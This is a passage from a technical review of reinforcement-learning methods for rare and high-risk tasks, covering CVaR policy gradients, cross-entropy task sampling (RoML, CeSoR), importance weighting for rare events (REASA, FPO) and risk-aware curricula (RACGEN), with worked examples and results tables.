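Zhu and colleagues then replayed the demonstrations of rare tasks more often. In the strongest version, the policy trained on the most common task only 1.7 times as often as on the rarest. Its average success over all ten tasks was 27.1%, compared with 26.5% without the change, and two milder versions scored 25.1%. Replaying the same five demonstrations more often made little difference. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the added failures to the first phase of the movement, when the arm finds and approaches the object, and concluded that the policy had seen too few examples to learn the spatial relations.

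Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, put more emphasis on how common tasks bias a policy. They placed one object to the left of a container and one to the right, and trained a policy to pick up whichever the instruction named. They kept the number of demonstrations for one object fixed and reduced the number for the other until the ratio was 20 to 1. As the imbalance grew, the policy moved more often towards the common object when told to pick up the rare one. The bias reversed when they swapped which object was common, so it was not a preference for left or right. The bias also grew when they masked the relevant parts of the image, as expected if the policy falls back on its most common movement when it cannot identify the target.

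The experiment does not separate the two explanations, because reducing the demonstrations of the rare task lowers both its weight and the variety of its examples. Adding demonstrations of the common task while keeping those of the rare task fixed would isolate the effect of weight. Together, the two papers suggest that without varied examples the policy does not reliably learn what to do on the rare task, and that the common task determines the mistake it then makes.

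Both papers study imitation learning, where sampling a rare task more often repeats the same recordings. A reinforcement learning agent in a simulator can attempt the task again from a new starting point and with different actions, so sampling it more often adds new experience as well as increasing the task's weight in training. That resampling failed in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence against oversampling in reinforcement learning.

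## Finding risky tasks by their low returns

To address the neglect of rare tasks, Greenberg and colleagues propose that training maximise CVaR over tasks instead of expected return, because each patient, client or driver faces a particular task rather than the average one. This approach identifies neglected tasks by their low returns, whatever the reason for them.

A more extreme option is to maximise the return on the worst task. Apart from the problem of unavoidable bad outcomes, this fails when there is no worst task. In the Khazad-Dum test environment, an agent can reach its goal by a long detour or over an exposed bridge, where it loses three points for each unit of rain. Rain intensity varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. Any policy that crosses the bridge therefore has a worst-case return of minus infinity, however improbable heavy rain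 is. CVaR at α = 0.01 takes the probabilities into account because it averages the return over the worst 1% of tasks. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023) uses the same objective for losses, but reverses α so that α = 0 gives the average over all tasks.

### Policy gradients for the worst outcomes

A policy gradient method runs the current policy for N episodes and then makes the actions from good episodes more probable and those from bad episodes less probable. For the average return, it estimates the gradient as

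(1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − b)gᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the return of episode i and gᵢ is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of its actions. The number b is a baseline. Any constant b gives the right gradient on average, because the probabilities of all possible episodes add up to 1, so the subtracted terms cancel. A well-chosen baseline makes the estimate less noisy. Most modern algorithms use a critic, a second network that predicts the return still to come from each state.

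Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the corresponding estimate for the CVaR of episode returns:

(1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q)gᵢ, summed over the episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q.

Here q is the α-quantile of the returns in the batch, and it is the only constant baseline that gives the right gradient in general. Suppose an update makes an episode in the tail, with return x, less probable. The tail must still contain a fraction α of all episodes, so episodes at its border, with return q, fill the gap. The gain is therefore q − x per unit of probability, and any other baseline would give the wrong gain.

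For example, suppose the worst 5% of episodes have returns of about 5, and the quantile is 8. The correct weight on these episodes is about −3, so the update makes them less probable. With a baseline of 0, the weight would be about +5, and the update would make them more probable. In average-return training, the larger weights on better episodes would counteract this, but the CVaR method discards those episodes.

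A critic's predictions generally differ from q, so using a critic biases the gradient. Some methods accept this bias, while others avoid critics and get noisier estimates. *EPOpt* (2016) uses a critic and trains policies on the worst-performing fraction of randomly sampled simulator settings.

The formula also wastes most episodes. In a batch of 400, only 20 contribute to the update at α = 0.05, and only four at α = 0.01. Discarding the rest increases the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 1/α. For small α, Tamar and colleagues recommended importance sampling, which draws more episodes from the tail and weights them to correct for the oversampling.

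### Why the bias disappears over tasks

Greenberg and colleagues proved in 2023 that the bias disappears when the tail consists of tasks instead of episodes. The gradient is then

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ φ(c)∇V(c) dc, taken over the tasks in the α-tail.

The proof works because the agent can change the probability of a bad episode but not the probability of heavy rain. As the policy changes, some tasks enter the α-tail and others leave it. Since φ stays fixed, the tasks that enter must have the same total probability as those that leave. All these tasks lie at the border of the tail, where V(c) equals the quantile, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. This leaves an ordinary policy gradient on each task in the tail. It includes both good and bad episodes on that task, so any constant baseline cancels as usual, and a critic is safe to use.

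The theorem assumes that V(c) varies continuously across tasks. On a finite list, one task's probability can fall partly inside the tail and partly outside it. The reasoning still works if we count only the part needed to bring the tail's total probability to α, unless several tasks tie at the tail's border.

The simplest algorithm based on this result is CVaR-ML (CVaR Meta Learning). It draws N tasks, runs the agent M times on each and averages the returns for each task. It then passes only the fraction α of tasks with the lowest averages to an existing meta-reinforcement-learning algorithm. A run can include several episodes on the same task, so that the agent has time to adapt.

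CVaR-ML still discards most of its data. It also only estimates V(c), and Greenberg and colleagues used a single run per task (M = 1) in their experiments. A task can then be selected because the agent happened to act badly or was unlucky, so the selection again depends on the agent's actions. The proof doesn't cover this case. The bias should be small if returns differ much more between tasks than between runs on the same task, and could be large otherwise.

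### Blindness to success

Training on the worst outcomes can also stop an agent from learning anything. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in the Guarded Maze. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32 points, and earns 16 for reaching the target. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an exponentially distributed number of points, with a mean of 32. The agent loses an average of 6.4 points to the guard across all crossings, but about 76 in the worst 5%. The short path therefore maximises the average return, while the long path maximises CVaR at α = 0.05.

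The standard CVaR policy gradient failed to learn the long path. At times the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these successes never fell among the worst 5%, so the update ignored them. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in the worst episodes, which all had a return of −32. The quantile q was then also −32, so every Rᵢ − q in the tail was zero and the gradient vanished.

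Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. Suppose a share β of the policy's episodes have the same lowest return, with β larger than α. The probability that training escapes within n updates is then at most

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely because their quantile estimates are more accurate.

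Taking the tail over tasks should help because successful episodes on risky tasks then stay in the training data. In the maze, an agent that took the long path in an episode with an expensive guard would learn from its success. This advantage is lost if the algorithm judges each task by a single run, because a successful run would remove the task from the tail.

The 2022 paper's remedy is soft risk scheduling. The schedule starts with a tail fraction of 1, which includes every episode, and lowers it steadily to α over the first 80% of training. EPOpt had earlier used a simpler version that made the first few updates on all episodes. Scheduling alone did not solve the maze, because early training on the average return taught the agent the short path and it never switched to the long one.

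The full method, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), also samples guards more often and raises the penalty they impose, so the agent can learn from episodes that succeed under bad conditions. CeSoR learned the long path, while the same sampler without scheduling still showed blindness to success. CeSoR corrects for the oversampling with importance weights limited to between 1/5 and 5. This limit probably contributes to the result, because exact weights would cancel the oversampling on average and restore the early preference for the short path.

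The second test, with α = 0.01, was a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic driver who brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% relative to the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than ordinary average-return training. In a third test, allocating servers to user requests, the standard method always kept eight servers running, while CeSoR normally used five and added more when demand rose.

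Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, object that soft risk scheduling may leave the agent stuck at the policy that maximises average return when that policy differs greatly from the one that maximises CVaR. One of their test environments is a betting game with 16 tokens, six rounds and an 80% chance of winning each bet. Betting everything each time maximises the average, at about 268 tokens, but loses everything in 74% of games. An agent that starts from this policy would have to change it greatly to become cautious.

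Their alternative keeps every episode but treats any return above a cap C as equal to C. CVaR is the largest value of t − E[max(t − X, 0)]/α over all t, and with t fixed at C, maximising this expression is the same as maximising the average capped return, min(X, C). This gives the same solution as maximising CVaR if C is the α-quantile of returns under the best CVaR policy. Nobody knows that quantile in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from the quantiles of recent batches. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) instead adds an objective based on the quantiles below α, which can also learn from all the data. Both methods work without control over which tasks the agent practises on, but they don't make rare tasks appear more often.

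### The cross-entropy method

If developers can choose the training tasks, they can avoid the waste by drawing risky tasks more often. Sampling from exactly the α-tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its former value. But nobody knows which tasks are in the tail, and the tail changes as the agent learns.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) finds such a region in steps. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) explains that the method grew out of work on estimating the probability of rare events. One example is a network of five links with random lengths, where the probability that the shortest route exceeds a given length is about 13 in a million. Ordinary simulation needed 100 million draws to estimate this probability with a relative error of 3%. The CEM first used five rounds of 1,000 draws to find link-length distributions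 that make long routes common. It then reached the same accuracy with 100,000 further draws, in about one two-thousandth of the computing time.

RoML (Robust Meta RL), the main algorithm in Greenberg and colleagues' 2023 paper, uses the CEM to choose tasks. It starts with the original task distribution φ and a sampling distribution ψ, which belongs to a chosen family and initially equals φ. Each round has seven steps:

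1. Draw N tasks, a fraction ν from φ and the rest from ψ. The draws from φ ensure that the agent keeps seeing the whole range of tasks, in case different ones become risky.
2. Run the agent on every task and record the returns.
3. Give the whole batch to the ordinary training algorithm.
4. Assign a weight of 1 to each task drawn from φ, and an importance weight of φ(z)/ψ(z) to each task z drawn from ψ.
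5. Use the weighted returns to estimate the α-quantile under φ. This is the border of the tail that the sampler aims for.
6. Find the β-quantile of the unweighted returns in the batch, usually with β = 0.2, and take the higher of the two quantiles as the threshold.
7. Refit ψ to the tasks with returns at or below the threshold, using their weights.

The two quantiles in steps 5 and 6 matter at different stages. At first, very few tasks in a batch fall in the α-tail, so the β-quantile ensures that about a fifth of the batch contributes to the refit. As ψ moves towards risky tasks, more than a fifth of the batch falls in the α-tail. The α-quantile is then higher than the β-quantile, which keeps the sampler from concentrating on an ever smaller group of extreme tasks.

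RoML uses the importance weights to estimate the quantile and refit the sampler, but not to train the agent. The agent therefore learns to maximise its average return over tasks drawn from ψ. This approximates maximising CVaR only to the extent that ψ approximates the tail. Training this way also means that RoML never discards successful runs, so it avoids the selection problem in CVaR-ML.

### One update by hand

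Suppose each task has a single parameter z, such as rain intensity, and φ is an exponential distribution with mean 1. In the first batch, the agent gets these returns:

| Task z | Return | Used in the refit | Importance weight in the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | No | 2.63 |
| 0.5 | 9 | No | 2.15 |
| 1 | 7 | No | 1.54 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | 0.79 |
| 4 | −5 | Yes | 0.21 |

With β = 0.4, the threshold is a return of 3, and the refit uses the worst two tasks. The mean of the best-fitting exponential distribution is the weighted mean of the selected tasks. All weights are 1 in the first batch, so the new mean is (2 + 4)/2 = 3.

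The density of φ at z is e^(−z), and the density of the new ψ is (1/3)e^(−z/3). If the next batch includes a task drawn from ψ at z = 3, its weight is

e^(−3) / [(1/3)e^(−1)] = 3e^(−2) ≈ 0.41.

ψ generates such tasks about two and a half times as often as φ does, so each counts for less than half as much.

Suppose the refit after the next batch uses tasks at z = 4 and z = 8. Their weights are 0.208 and 0.014, so the new mean is 4.26. Without weights, the mean would be 6, and repeated rounds could push the sampler well past the intended tail.

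If returns always fall as z rises, the worst 5% of tasks are those with z above ln 20, or about 3.0, and their mean z is about 4.0. The sampler should therefore settle on an exponential distribution with a mean of about 4.0. Only 47% of its draws would come from the tail, because its density is highest at zero. This is about nine times the original 5%, but less than half of the ideal twentyfold gain.

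### Khazad-Dum and MuJoCo

Greenberg and colleagues first tested RoML and CVaR-ML in Khazad-Dum at α = 0.01, adding them to VariBAD, a meta-learning algorithm that estimates the current task from experience. An episode lasts 32 steps, and the agent loses at most one point for time. The mean rain intensity is 0.1, so if the rain penalty applies once per crossing, the agent loses an average of 0.3 points across all tasks but about 1.7 in the wettest 1%.

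Plain VariBAD learned to use the bridge and sometimes fell into the abyss. RoML and CVaR-ML both learned to take the detour and had better returns in the worst 1% of tasks, but RoML learned considerably faster. The sampler initially chose rainier tasks. Once the agent avoided the bridge, rain no longer affected its return, and the sampler gradually went back to the original distribution.

The harder tests used a running cheetah, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant" in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Tasks differed in the target speed or location, the body's mass, or a combination of mass, head size and damping. Three more sets of tasks each varied ten randomly chosen properties of the cheetah. The table shows the mean return on the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks, averaged over 30 training runs with different random seeds.

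| Task set | VariBAD | VariBAD with RoML | CVaR-ML | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | −202 | −184 | −897 | −725 |
| HalfCheetah-Mass | 1072 | 1259 | 38 | 438 |
| HalfCheetah-Body | 835 | 935 | 76 | 218 |
| HalfCheetah, ten properties (a) | 1126 | 1227 | 120 | 229 |
| HalfCheetah, ten properties (b) | 1536 | 1697 | 141 | 354 |
| HalfCheetah, ten properties (c) | 988 | 999 | 81 | 81 |
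| Humanoid-Velocity | 801 | 833 | – | – |
| Humanoid-Mass | 1283 | 1378 | – | – |
| Humanoid-Body | 1290 | 1365 | – | – |
| Ant-Goal | −500 | −454 | – | – |
| Ant-Mass | 1370 | 1385 | – | – |
| Ant-Body | 1365 | 1368 | – | – |

RoML scored higher than plain VariBAD on all twelve sets, with the same settings for the underlying algorithm. The clearest gain was 17% on HalfCheetah-Mass. Ant-Body and the third ten-property set were close to ties, with gains of 0.2% and 1.1%. On Humanoid-Mass, the agent learned to lean forward when its body was heavy, so that gravity helped pull it along.

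RoML also improved the scores of PEARL, another meta-learning algorithm, on all six cheetah sets, but the gains ranged from 6% on HalfCheetah-Mass to almost nothing on the first ten-property set. The choice of algorithm sometimes mattered more than the choice of training tasks. On the third ten-property set, PEARL without RoML scored 1016, higher than VariBAD with RoML.

CVaR-ML failed on every cheetah set, even after long training. Its average return over all tasks was also very low (113 on HalfCheetah-Mass, against 1558 for VariBAD), so it had not simply given up performance on easy tasks to improve on hard ones. Greenberg and colleagues suggest the reduced batch size may be the cause. Judging each task by a single run could also have contributed, since the algorithm would often discard the agent's early successes.

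PAIRED, which chooses tasks by an estimate of regret, also did much worse than RoML. This is weak evidence against regret as a signal, because the comparison doesn't separate the choice of tasks from the quality of the learning algorithm. PAIRED's average return was low too (662 on HalfCheetah-Mass), and Greenberg and colleagues ran it with the settings from its original paper instead of building it on VariBAD. CeSoR, which they built on a standard algorithm without meta-learning, scored 902 on HalfCheetah-Mass and also fell below plain VariBAD on the other five cheetah sets.

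Another test replaced the CEM with a simpler sampler. This sampler recorded the five tasks with the lowest returns among the first 100, then trained the agent only on those five. It scored 839 on HalfCheetah-Body, about the same as plain VariBAD. On the three ten-property sets it scored 1056, 1340 and 978, all below VariBAD. Five tasks are a narrow basis for training, and tasks that are hard for an untrained agent may not stay the hardest. The result supports updating the choice of tasks during training, but it doesn't show that the CEM is better than other samplers that do so.

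None of these experiments used a heavy-tailed task distribution. The MuJoCo distributions are uniform, or log-uniform for mass and similar properties, and the rain in Khazad-Dum follows an exponential distribution. The risky MuJoCo tasks were therefore no rarer than other tasks from the same distribution. The results are good evidence that oversampling low-return tasks improves the lowest returns, but they don't show how well the sampler finds risky tasks that are also rare.

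### What the sampler assumes

RoML requires control over at least some properties of the training tasks. Simulators usually allow this, and developers can also choose on which roads and at what hours a self-driving car collects data. RoML still has to run the agent on a task, or on similar tasks, to estimate its risk, unlike the learned risk predictors from later work.

The algorithm also requires φ, since every importance weight contains φ(z). If the assumed φ gives extreme tasks too little probability, the algorithm will underestimate their share of the α-tail. This is a serious concern when the task distribution is heavy-tailed, because developers have few observations from which to estimate its tail.

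The third assumption is that a simple family of distributions can describe where the risky tasks are. Such a family lets the sampler generalise from a few tasks to a continuous range, but most convenient families have a single peak. In the point-mass room where door positions follow a clipped Cauchy distribution, the risky doors lie at both ends. A distribution with one peak can either concentrate on one end or spread across the room, in which case many episodes use easy doors in the middle.

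Most MuJoCo properties use an even more restrictive family, the Beta distributions with parameters 2m and 2 − 2m, where m is the mean after rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1. At m = 0.5 the distribution is uniform, and for any other m its density rises from one end of the range to the other. The sampler could therefore favour heavy bodies or light ones, but not both, and it could not concentrate on tasks in the middle. This suits properties such as mass if difficulty increases in one direction.

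A single distant task can also dominate the refit when φ has heavier tails than ψ. For example, if φ is a Cauchy distribution and ψ is normal, the weight φ(z)/ψ(z) grows without limit far from the centre. Clipping the weights prevents this but introduces bias. Another option is to choose a heavy-tailed family for ψ as well. Asmussen, Kroese and Rubinstein (2003) did this with Pareto and Weibull distributions in *Heavy Tails, Importance Sampling and Cross–Entropy*, and their estimates came close to the lowest variance possible within each family.

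Tasks without a natural order, such as sets of image classes, are harder to handle. If each task had its own adjustable probability, results on one task would give the sampler no information about the others, so it would have to draw each rare task to detect that the agent does badly on it.

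## Keeping the average as the goal and sampling rare tasks more often

Training for CVaR deliberately gives up some average return, which other researchers consider unnecessary. If φ correctly describes how often each task occurs, the average already gives rare tasks their proper weight. A task of probability 0.001 on which the agent could gain 5,000 points counts as much as a task of probability 0.5 on which it could gain 10. On this view, an agent neglects rare tasks because it gets too little practice on them, so developers should sample those tasks more often in training and keep the average as the goal.

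### Importance weights for rare events

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) considers events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a broken network link or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. A simulator can produce these events more often than they occur in reality. Suppose a rare event has probability ε at each step and the simulator raises this to ε̂. The learning algorithm then multiplies the return it observes by an importance weight of ε/ε̂ after a rare event and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after an ordinary step. On average, the weights cancel the change in rate.

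For example, suppose an ordinary step returns 1, and an event of probability 0.001 returns 10,000. The mean is about 11, but the standard deviation of a single draw is 316, so ordinary sampling needs more than 80,000 draws to estimate the mean with a standard error of 10%. Now suppose the simulator raises the event's probability to 10/11 and multiplies each return by its original probability divided by its new one. A rare draw then contributes 10,000 × 0.001/(10/11) = 11, and an ordinary draw contributes 1 × 0.999/(1/11) ≈ 11, so any single draw gives an estimate close to the mean.

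The best rate in this example is the event's share of the total value, 10 out of 11. Nobody knows this share in advance, so Frank and colleagues' algorithm, REASA, estimates it during the simulation. The estimate, ε̂, starts at 1/2. REASA keeps running estimates of how much rare events and ordinary steps each contribute to the value, and sets ε̂ to the rare events' share. Upper and lower limits on ε̂ ensure that the simulation always includes both rare events and ordinary steps.

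The first test used random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state, where ε was 0.001 and the rare reward averaged 10,000. For each transition that REASA received, ordinary temporal-difference learning received 2,300, which gave a 90% chance of including a rare event. Over 70 runs, REASA's estimates were still more accurate. They were almost as good as those of an older method that can be used only when every transition probability in the simulator is known and can be controlled.

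The second test evaluated a simple policy for building a telecommunications network between ten cities. The policy connects the cities in a tree, so any broken link cuts the network in two. REASA raised the daily probability of a failure from 0.00896 to 0.155 and quickly settled on a value for the network. Ordinary learning fluctuated widely but eventually reached the same value, as it should if the weights are correct. (The natural rate in the paper seems slightly off. Nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days, as the paper specifies, would give 0.0062.)

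Both tests only estimate the value of a fixed policy, and they assume that the developer knows ε and can identify which events are rare and important. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* studies this estimation problem without changing how often the rare events occur. It proves that, in environments with finitely many states, a least-squares version of temporal-difference learning can estimate very small values far more efficiently than averaging simulated outcomes.

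### From evaluating a policy to improving one

*FIRE* (2022) applies Frank and colleagues' idea to learning. It trains a program that decides where to run and back up services on a network whose servers occasionally fail. The simulator produces failures more often than they occur in practice, and the algorithm applies the same kind of correction while the policy changes.

However, correct weights may not be enough for learning. In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) also aim to maximise the average return, but they deliberately leave the weights out. Their method, FPO, chooses how often to sample each task before each policy update. After the update, it measures the new policy's average return under the true task distribution, either by running every task and weighting the results by probability or, for a continuous range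 of tasks, by numerical integration. It fits a statistical model to these measurements to predict which sampling distribution will most improve that average at the next update.

In one test, a simulated cheetah should run at speed 2 in 98% of episodes. In the other 2%, the target speed is 4 and the cheetah can earn a large bonus. The policy can't observe which target applies. Ordinary training and OFFER both produced policies that ignored the bonus. OFFER is an earlier method that chooses its sampling distribution to reduce gradient noise and uses importance weights to correct for the changed sampling. FPO learned to collect the bonus. It made the rare target appear in about half of the training episodes at first, and later in about 60%.

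The most informative comparison is with a version that ran both tasks at every update and weighted their gradients by 0.98 and 0.02, which removes the noise from sampling tasks. This version beat ordinary training but remained far below FPO, so that noise was not the whole problem. It probably fell short because small steps in the direction of the true average lead to a policy suited to speed 2, and reaching the better policy requires passing through worse ones. Oversampling the rare target changes the direction of the steps, and importance weights would undo that change.

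In a second test, a four-legged robot had a 5% chance of damage that sharply lowered its return whenever its speed exceeded 2. With ordinary training, the robot learned to run faster, and its true average return fell. FPO avoided this by raising the chance of damage to about 50% during training. Fixing the chance anywhere from 30% to 70% eventually worked equally well but took longer, so the exact amount of oversampling mattered little for the final result in this environment.

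Paul and colleagues tested FPO from ten random starts in each environment. Like *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016), FPO doesn't need to know in advance which settings cause trouble, but the 2016 method works only for policies with few parameters. FPO measures the true average after every update, which requires a known φ and a small set or low-dimensional range of tasks. With thousands of separate tasks, this step would take more computation than the training.

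### Remembering rare states

Fernandes and colleagues add an episodic memory to IMPALA so that the agent can make more use of the few rare episodes it gets. They leave the goal and the training tasks unchanged. The memory stores image features together with the internal state of the agent's recurrent network. When the agent meets a new situation, it retrieves the most similar stored items and feeds a weighted average of their internal states back into the network.

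The memory should hold rare states, but no labels mark which states are rare. The method therefore copies each recent image, adds noise to the copy and blacks out a rectangle in it. It then trains the network to match each copy to its original among other images. The network trains on common scenes more often, so these usually become easy to match, while rare scenes keep a higher error. The method uses a running average of this error as the rarity score and adds the highest-scoring states to the memory at regular intervals.

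The table gives median success rates over three runs, in per cent. 3DWorld is a new environment in which the agent looks for coloured boxes on seven fixed maps. The third column shows the effect of the memory alone. The fourth adds the image-matching task but fills the memory with randomly chosen states, and the last fills it with states scored as rare.

| Setting | IMPALA | With memory | With matching, random states | With matching, rare states |
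|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, rarest | 0.0 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Gridworld, all equally often | 41.1 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 66.3 |
| 3DWorld, rarest | 33.3 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 55.6 |
| 3DWorld, all equally often | 65.6 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Labyrinth, rarest | 5.0 | 23.1 | 27.5 | 32.2 |
| Labyrinth, all equally often | 27.9 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Labyrinth reversed, rarest | 4.1 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 25.3 |
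| Labyrinth reversed, all equally often | 21.3 | 38.6 | 39.0 | 47.1 |

Much of the gain comes simply from having a memory. In the gridworld, choosing rare states added almost nothing on the four rarest combinations but 14 points on all hundred, so the moderately rare ones benefited. In 3DWorld, choosing rare states added more than 12 points on the rarest tasks.

The gridworld results also depend heavily on the settings. In a separate test, the score on the rarest combinations was 0% when the agent retrieved 2 or 8 memories, 49.9% with 16 and 24.9% with 32. A common image can also be hard to match if it is cluttered or noisy. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the stored internal states limit this problem because reward also shapes them, but the score used to select states for the memory is based only on the matching error.

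A memory also can't supply experience the agent never had. The most developed attempt to give agents more practice on a heavy-tailed task distribution changes the training tasks, building on a method for ordering them.

### Self-paced reinforcement learning

An agent that never succeeds on a hard task learns little from practising it, so a curriculum starts with easier tasks and moves towards the target distribution φ. In self-paced reinforcement learning, the agent's own results determine how fast the curriculum moves. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version that later work on heavy tails adopted.

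The method compares distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. After each round of training, it chooses the next task distribution ϱₖ so as to

minimise D(ϱₖ ‖ φ), subject to J(π, ϱₖ) ≥ δ and D(ϱₖ₋₁ ‖ ϱₖ) ≤ κ.

J(π, ϱₖ) is the current policy's average return on tasks drawn from ϱₖ. The first constraint keeps this average at or above a chosen level δ, so the curriculum advances only as far as the agent can maintain that return. The second limits how much the distribution can change in one round, partly because the algorithm has to predict returns on tasks it has rarely tried, and these predictions become unreliable far from the current distribution.

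For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between their means. A limit of κ = 0.02 would allow the mean to move up to 0.2σ per round. With σ = 0.7, moving the average door position from 0 to 3.5 would take at least 25 rounds, and more if the agent's returns fell below δ.

To predict J(π, ϱₖ) without running new episodes, the algorithm reweights the last batch by ϱₖ(c)/ϱₖ₋₁(c). It uses these weights only to choose the next distribution. The agent trains on unweighted episodes from a temporarily altered distribution, and the curriculum ends at φ if the agent keeps meeting the performance constraint.

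Self-paced training can raise reward substantially when direct training gets stuck. In a point-mass environment with a small door as the target, Klink and colleagues report a final reward of 8.94 with the curriculum and 2.37 without it. Both used the same learning algorithm. On a task where a robot arm catches balls, the reward was 53.9 with the curriculum and 22.1 without it. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs.

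The point-mass target was essentially a single hard task. By contrast, a curriculum towards a heavy-tailed target ends at a distribution where each distant door is as unlikely as before. The agent is better prepared when it reaches φ, but it then gets no extra practice on the tail.

### A second curriculum for risky tasks

Koprulu and colleagues address this with RACGEN (Risk-Aware Curriculum Generation), which runs two curricula at once. The primary curriculum is self-paced and moves towards φ. The auxiliary curriculum uses the cross-entropy method to find tasks with low returns under the current primary distribution. Each round has six steps:

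1. Draw some tasks from the primary distribution ϱ and others from the auxiliary distribution ϱ̃, and run the agent on all of them.
2. Train the agent on all the episodes together, without importance weights.
3. Use the primary episodes to choose the next primary distribution, under the two constraints above.
4. Find the α-quantile of the primary returns and the β-quantile of all returns, with β larger than the final α, and take the higher of the two as the threshold.
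5. Refit the auxiliary distribution to the tasks with returns at or below the threshold, weighted by ϱ(c)/ϱ̃(c).
6. Lower α for the next round.

As in soft risk scheduling, α falls steadily from 1 to its final value, so the auxiliary curriculum follows the primary one at first and concentrates on risky tasks only later.

The algorithm selects auxiliary tasks only by return, although Koprulu and colleagues describe them as rare and risky. The agent therefore gets no extra practice on a rare task that it does well. Among the risky tasks, the importance weights favour those that are common under the primary distribution. The method relies on rare tasks also being risky, as they are at the far ends of the point-mass room. *TARS*, by contrast, includes rarity directly in its weights.

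The paper also defines risk differently in its text and its algorithm. In the text, a task is risky if its return is below the CVaR, while the algorithm selects tasks with returns up to a quantile. If returns were spread evenly between 0 and 10 and α were 0.2, the CVaR would be 1 and the quantile 2. The text's definition would cover 10% of episodes and the algorithm would select 20%, or more if the β-quantile were higher. The difference matters little for training, since a wider group gives the refit more data, but the tasks marked as risky in the paper's illustrations are not exactly those the algorithm would select.

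Step 5 has a more serious problem. The printed algorithm applies the same weight to every episode, although some tasks came from the primary distribution and need no correction for auxiliary sampling. In Greenberg and colleagues' RoML, tasks drawn from the original distribution have a weight of 1. If RACGEN's code matches the printed version, it gives too little weight to risky tasks in the primary sample, which pulls the auxiliary distribution back towards less risky ones.

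### Point mass and lunar lander

In the first experiment, each task specified the door's position and width. Koprulu and colleagues used a Cauchy target distribution centred on position 3.5 and width 0.5, with scales of 0.7 for position and 0.5 for width. The primary curriculum began with wide doors near the middle of the room. By the end, the auxiliary tasks were centred on a position of about 5.4, which is 2.7 scale units to the right of the target's centre. About 11% of doors in the target distribution are further right than that.

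Door width complicates this test of rare tasks because the narrowest door allowed is 0.5, which is also the centre of the target distribution. If clipping raises every smaller width to 0.5, as in the one-dimensional example, half of all doors have the minimum width. The most common width is then also the hardest, so only the door's position gives the distribution a tail of difficult tasks.

The second experiment used lunar lander, in which an agent lands a pod under different gravity and wind. The target was a Cauchy distribution centred on a gravity of −7 and a wind power of 5, each with a scale of 1. The curriculum began near the gravity of Mars with no wind.

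The two simple baselines in the comparison were Default, which trains on tasks drawn from φ, and Default-CEM, which adds tasks chosen by the cross-entropy method but uses no primary curriculum. SPDL is self-paced reinforcement learning alone. The suffix N marks versions restricted to normal distributions.

| Method | How it chooses tasks | Point mass (10 runs) | Lunar lander (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
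| RACGEN | Self-paced, plus low returns | Highest average, still rising at the end | Higher median and narrower spread than Default-CEM |
| RACGEN-N | The same, normal distributions only | About level with CURROT | Not tested |
| CURROT | Moves towards the target by another distance measure | Below RACGEN | Below RACGEN and Default-CEM |
| SPDL | Self-paced only | Below RACGEN | Below RACGEN and Default-CEM |
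| SPDL-N | Self-paced, normal distributions only | Slightly below SPDL | Not tested |
| Default-CEM | Target distribution, plus low returns | Fast start, then stopped improving | Above Default |
| Default | Target distribution | Fast start, then stopped improving | Below RACGEN and Default-CEM |
| ALP-GMM | Learning progress | No better than Default | Below RACGEN and Default-CEM |
| PLR | Estimated learning potential | No better than Default | Below RACGEN and Default-CEM |
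| VDS | Disagreement between value estimates | No better than Default | Below RACGEN and Default-CEM |
| GoalGAN | Intermediate difficulty | No better than Default | Below RACGEN and Default-CEM |

RACGEN seems to have succeeded for different reasons in the two environments. In the point-mass room, the cross-entropy method without a curriculum stopped improving early, so a gradual start seems to have been essential. RACGEN's lead over SPDL shows that the auxiliary tasks also helped. In lunar lander, the curriculum methods that did not focus on low returns did poorly, while Default-CEM came close to RACGEN, so most of the benefit there seems to come from oversampling risky tasks. Koprulu and colleagues claim no significant difference between RACGEN and Default-CEM in lunar lander, and the weaker evidence for the curriculum comes from only five runs. RACGEN also lost some return on the easiest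 landings.

### What the significance tests count

Koprulu and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. They report that RACGEN's returns in point-mass are higher than those of every other method (p < 0.0001). In lunar lander, RACGEN and Default-CEM beat Default (p < 0.01) and the other methods (p < 0.0001). It is unclear whether the tests compare training runs or individual episodes, but the plots show the distribution of all returns, which suggests episodes.

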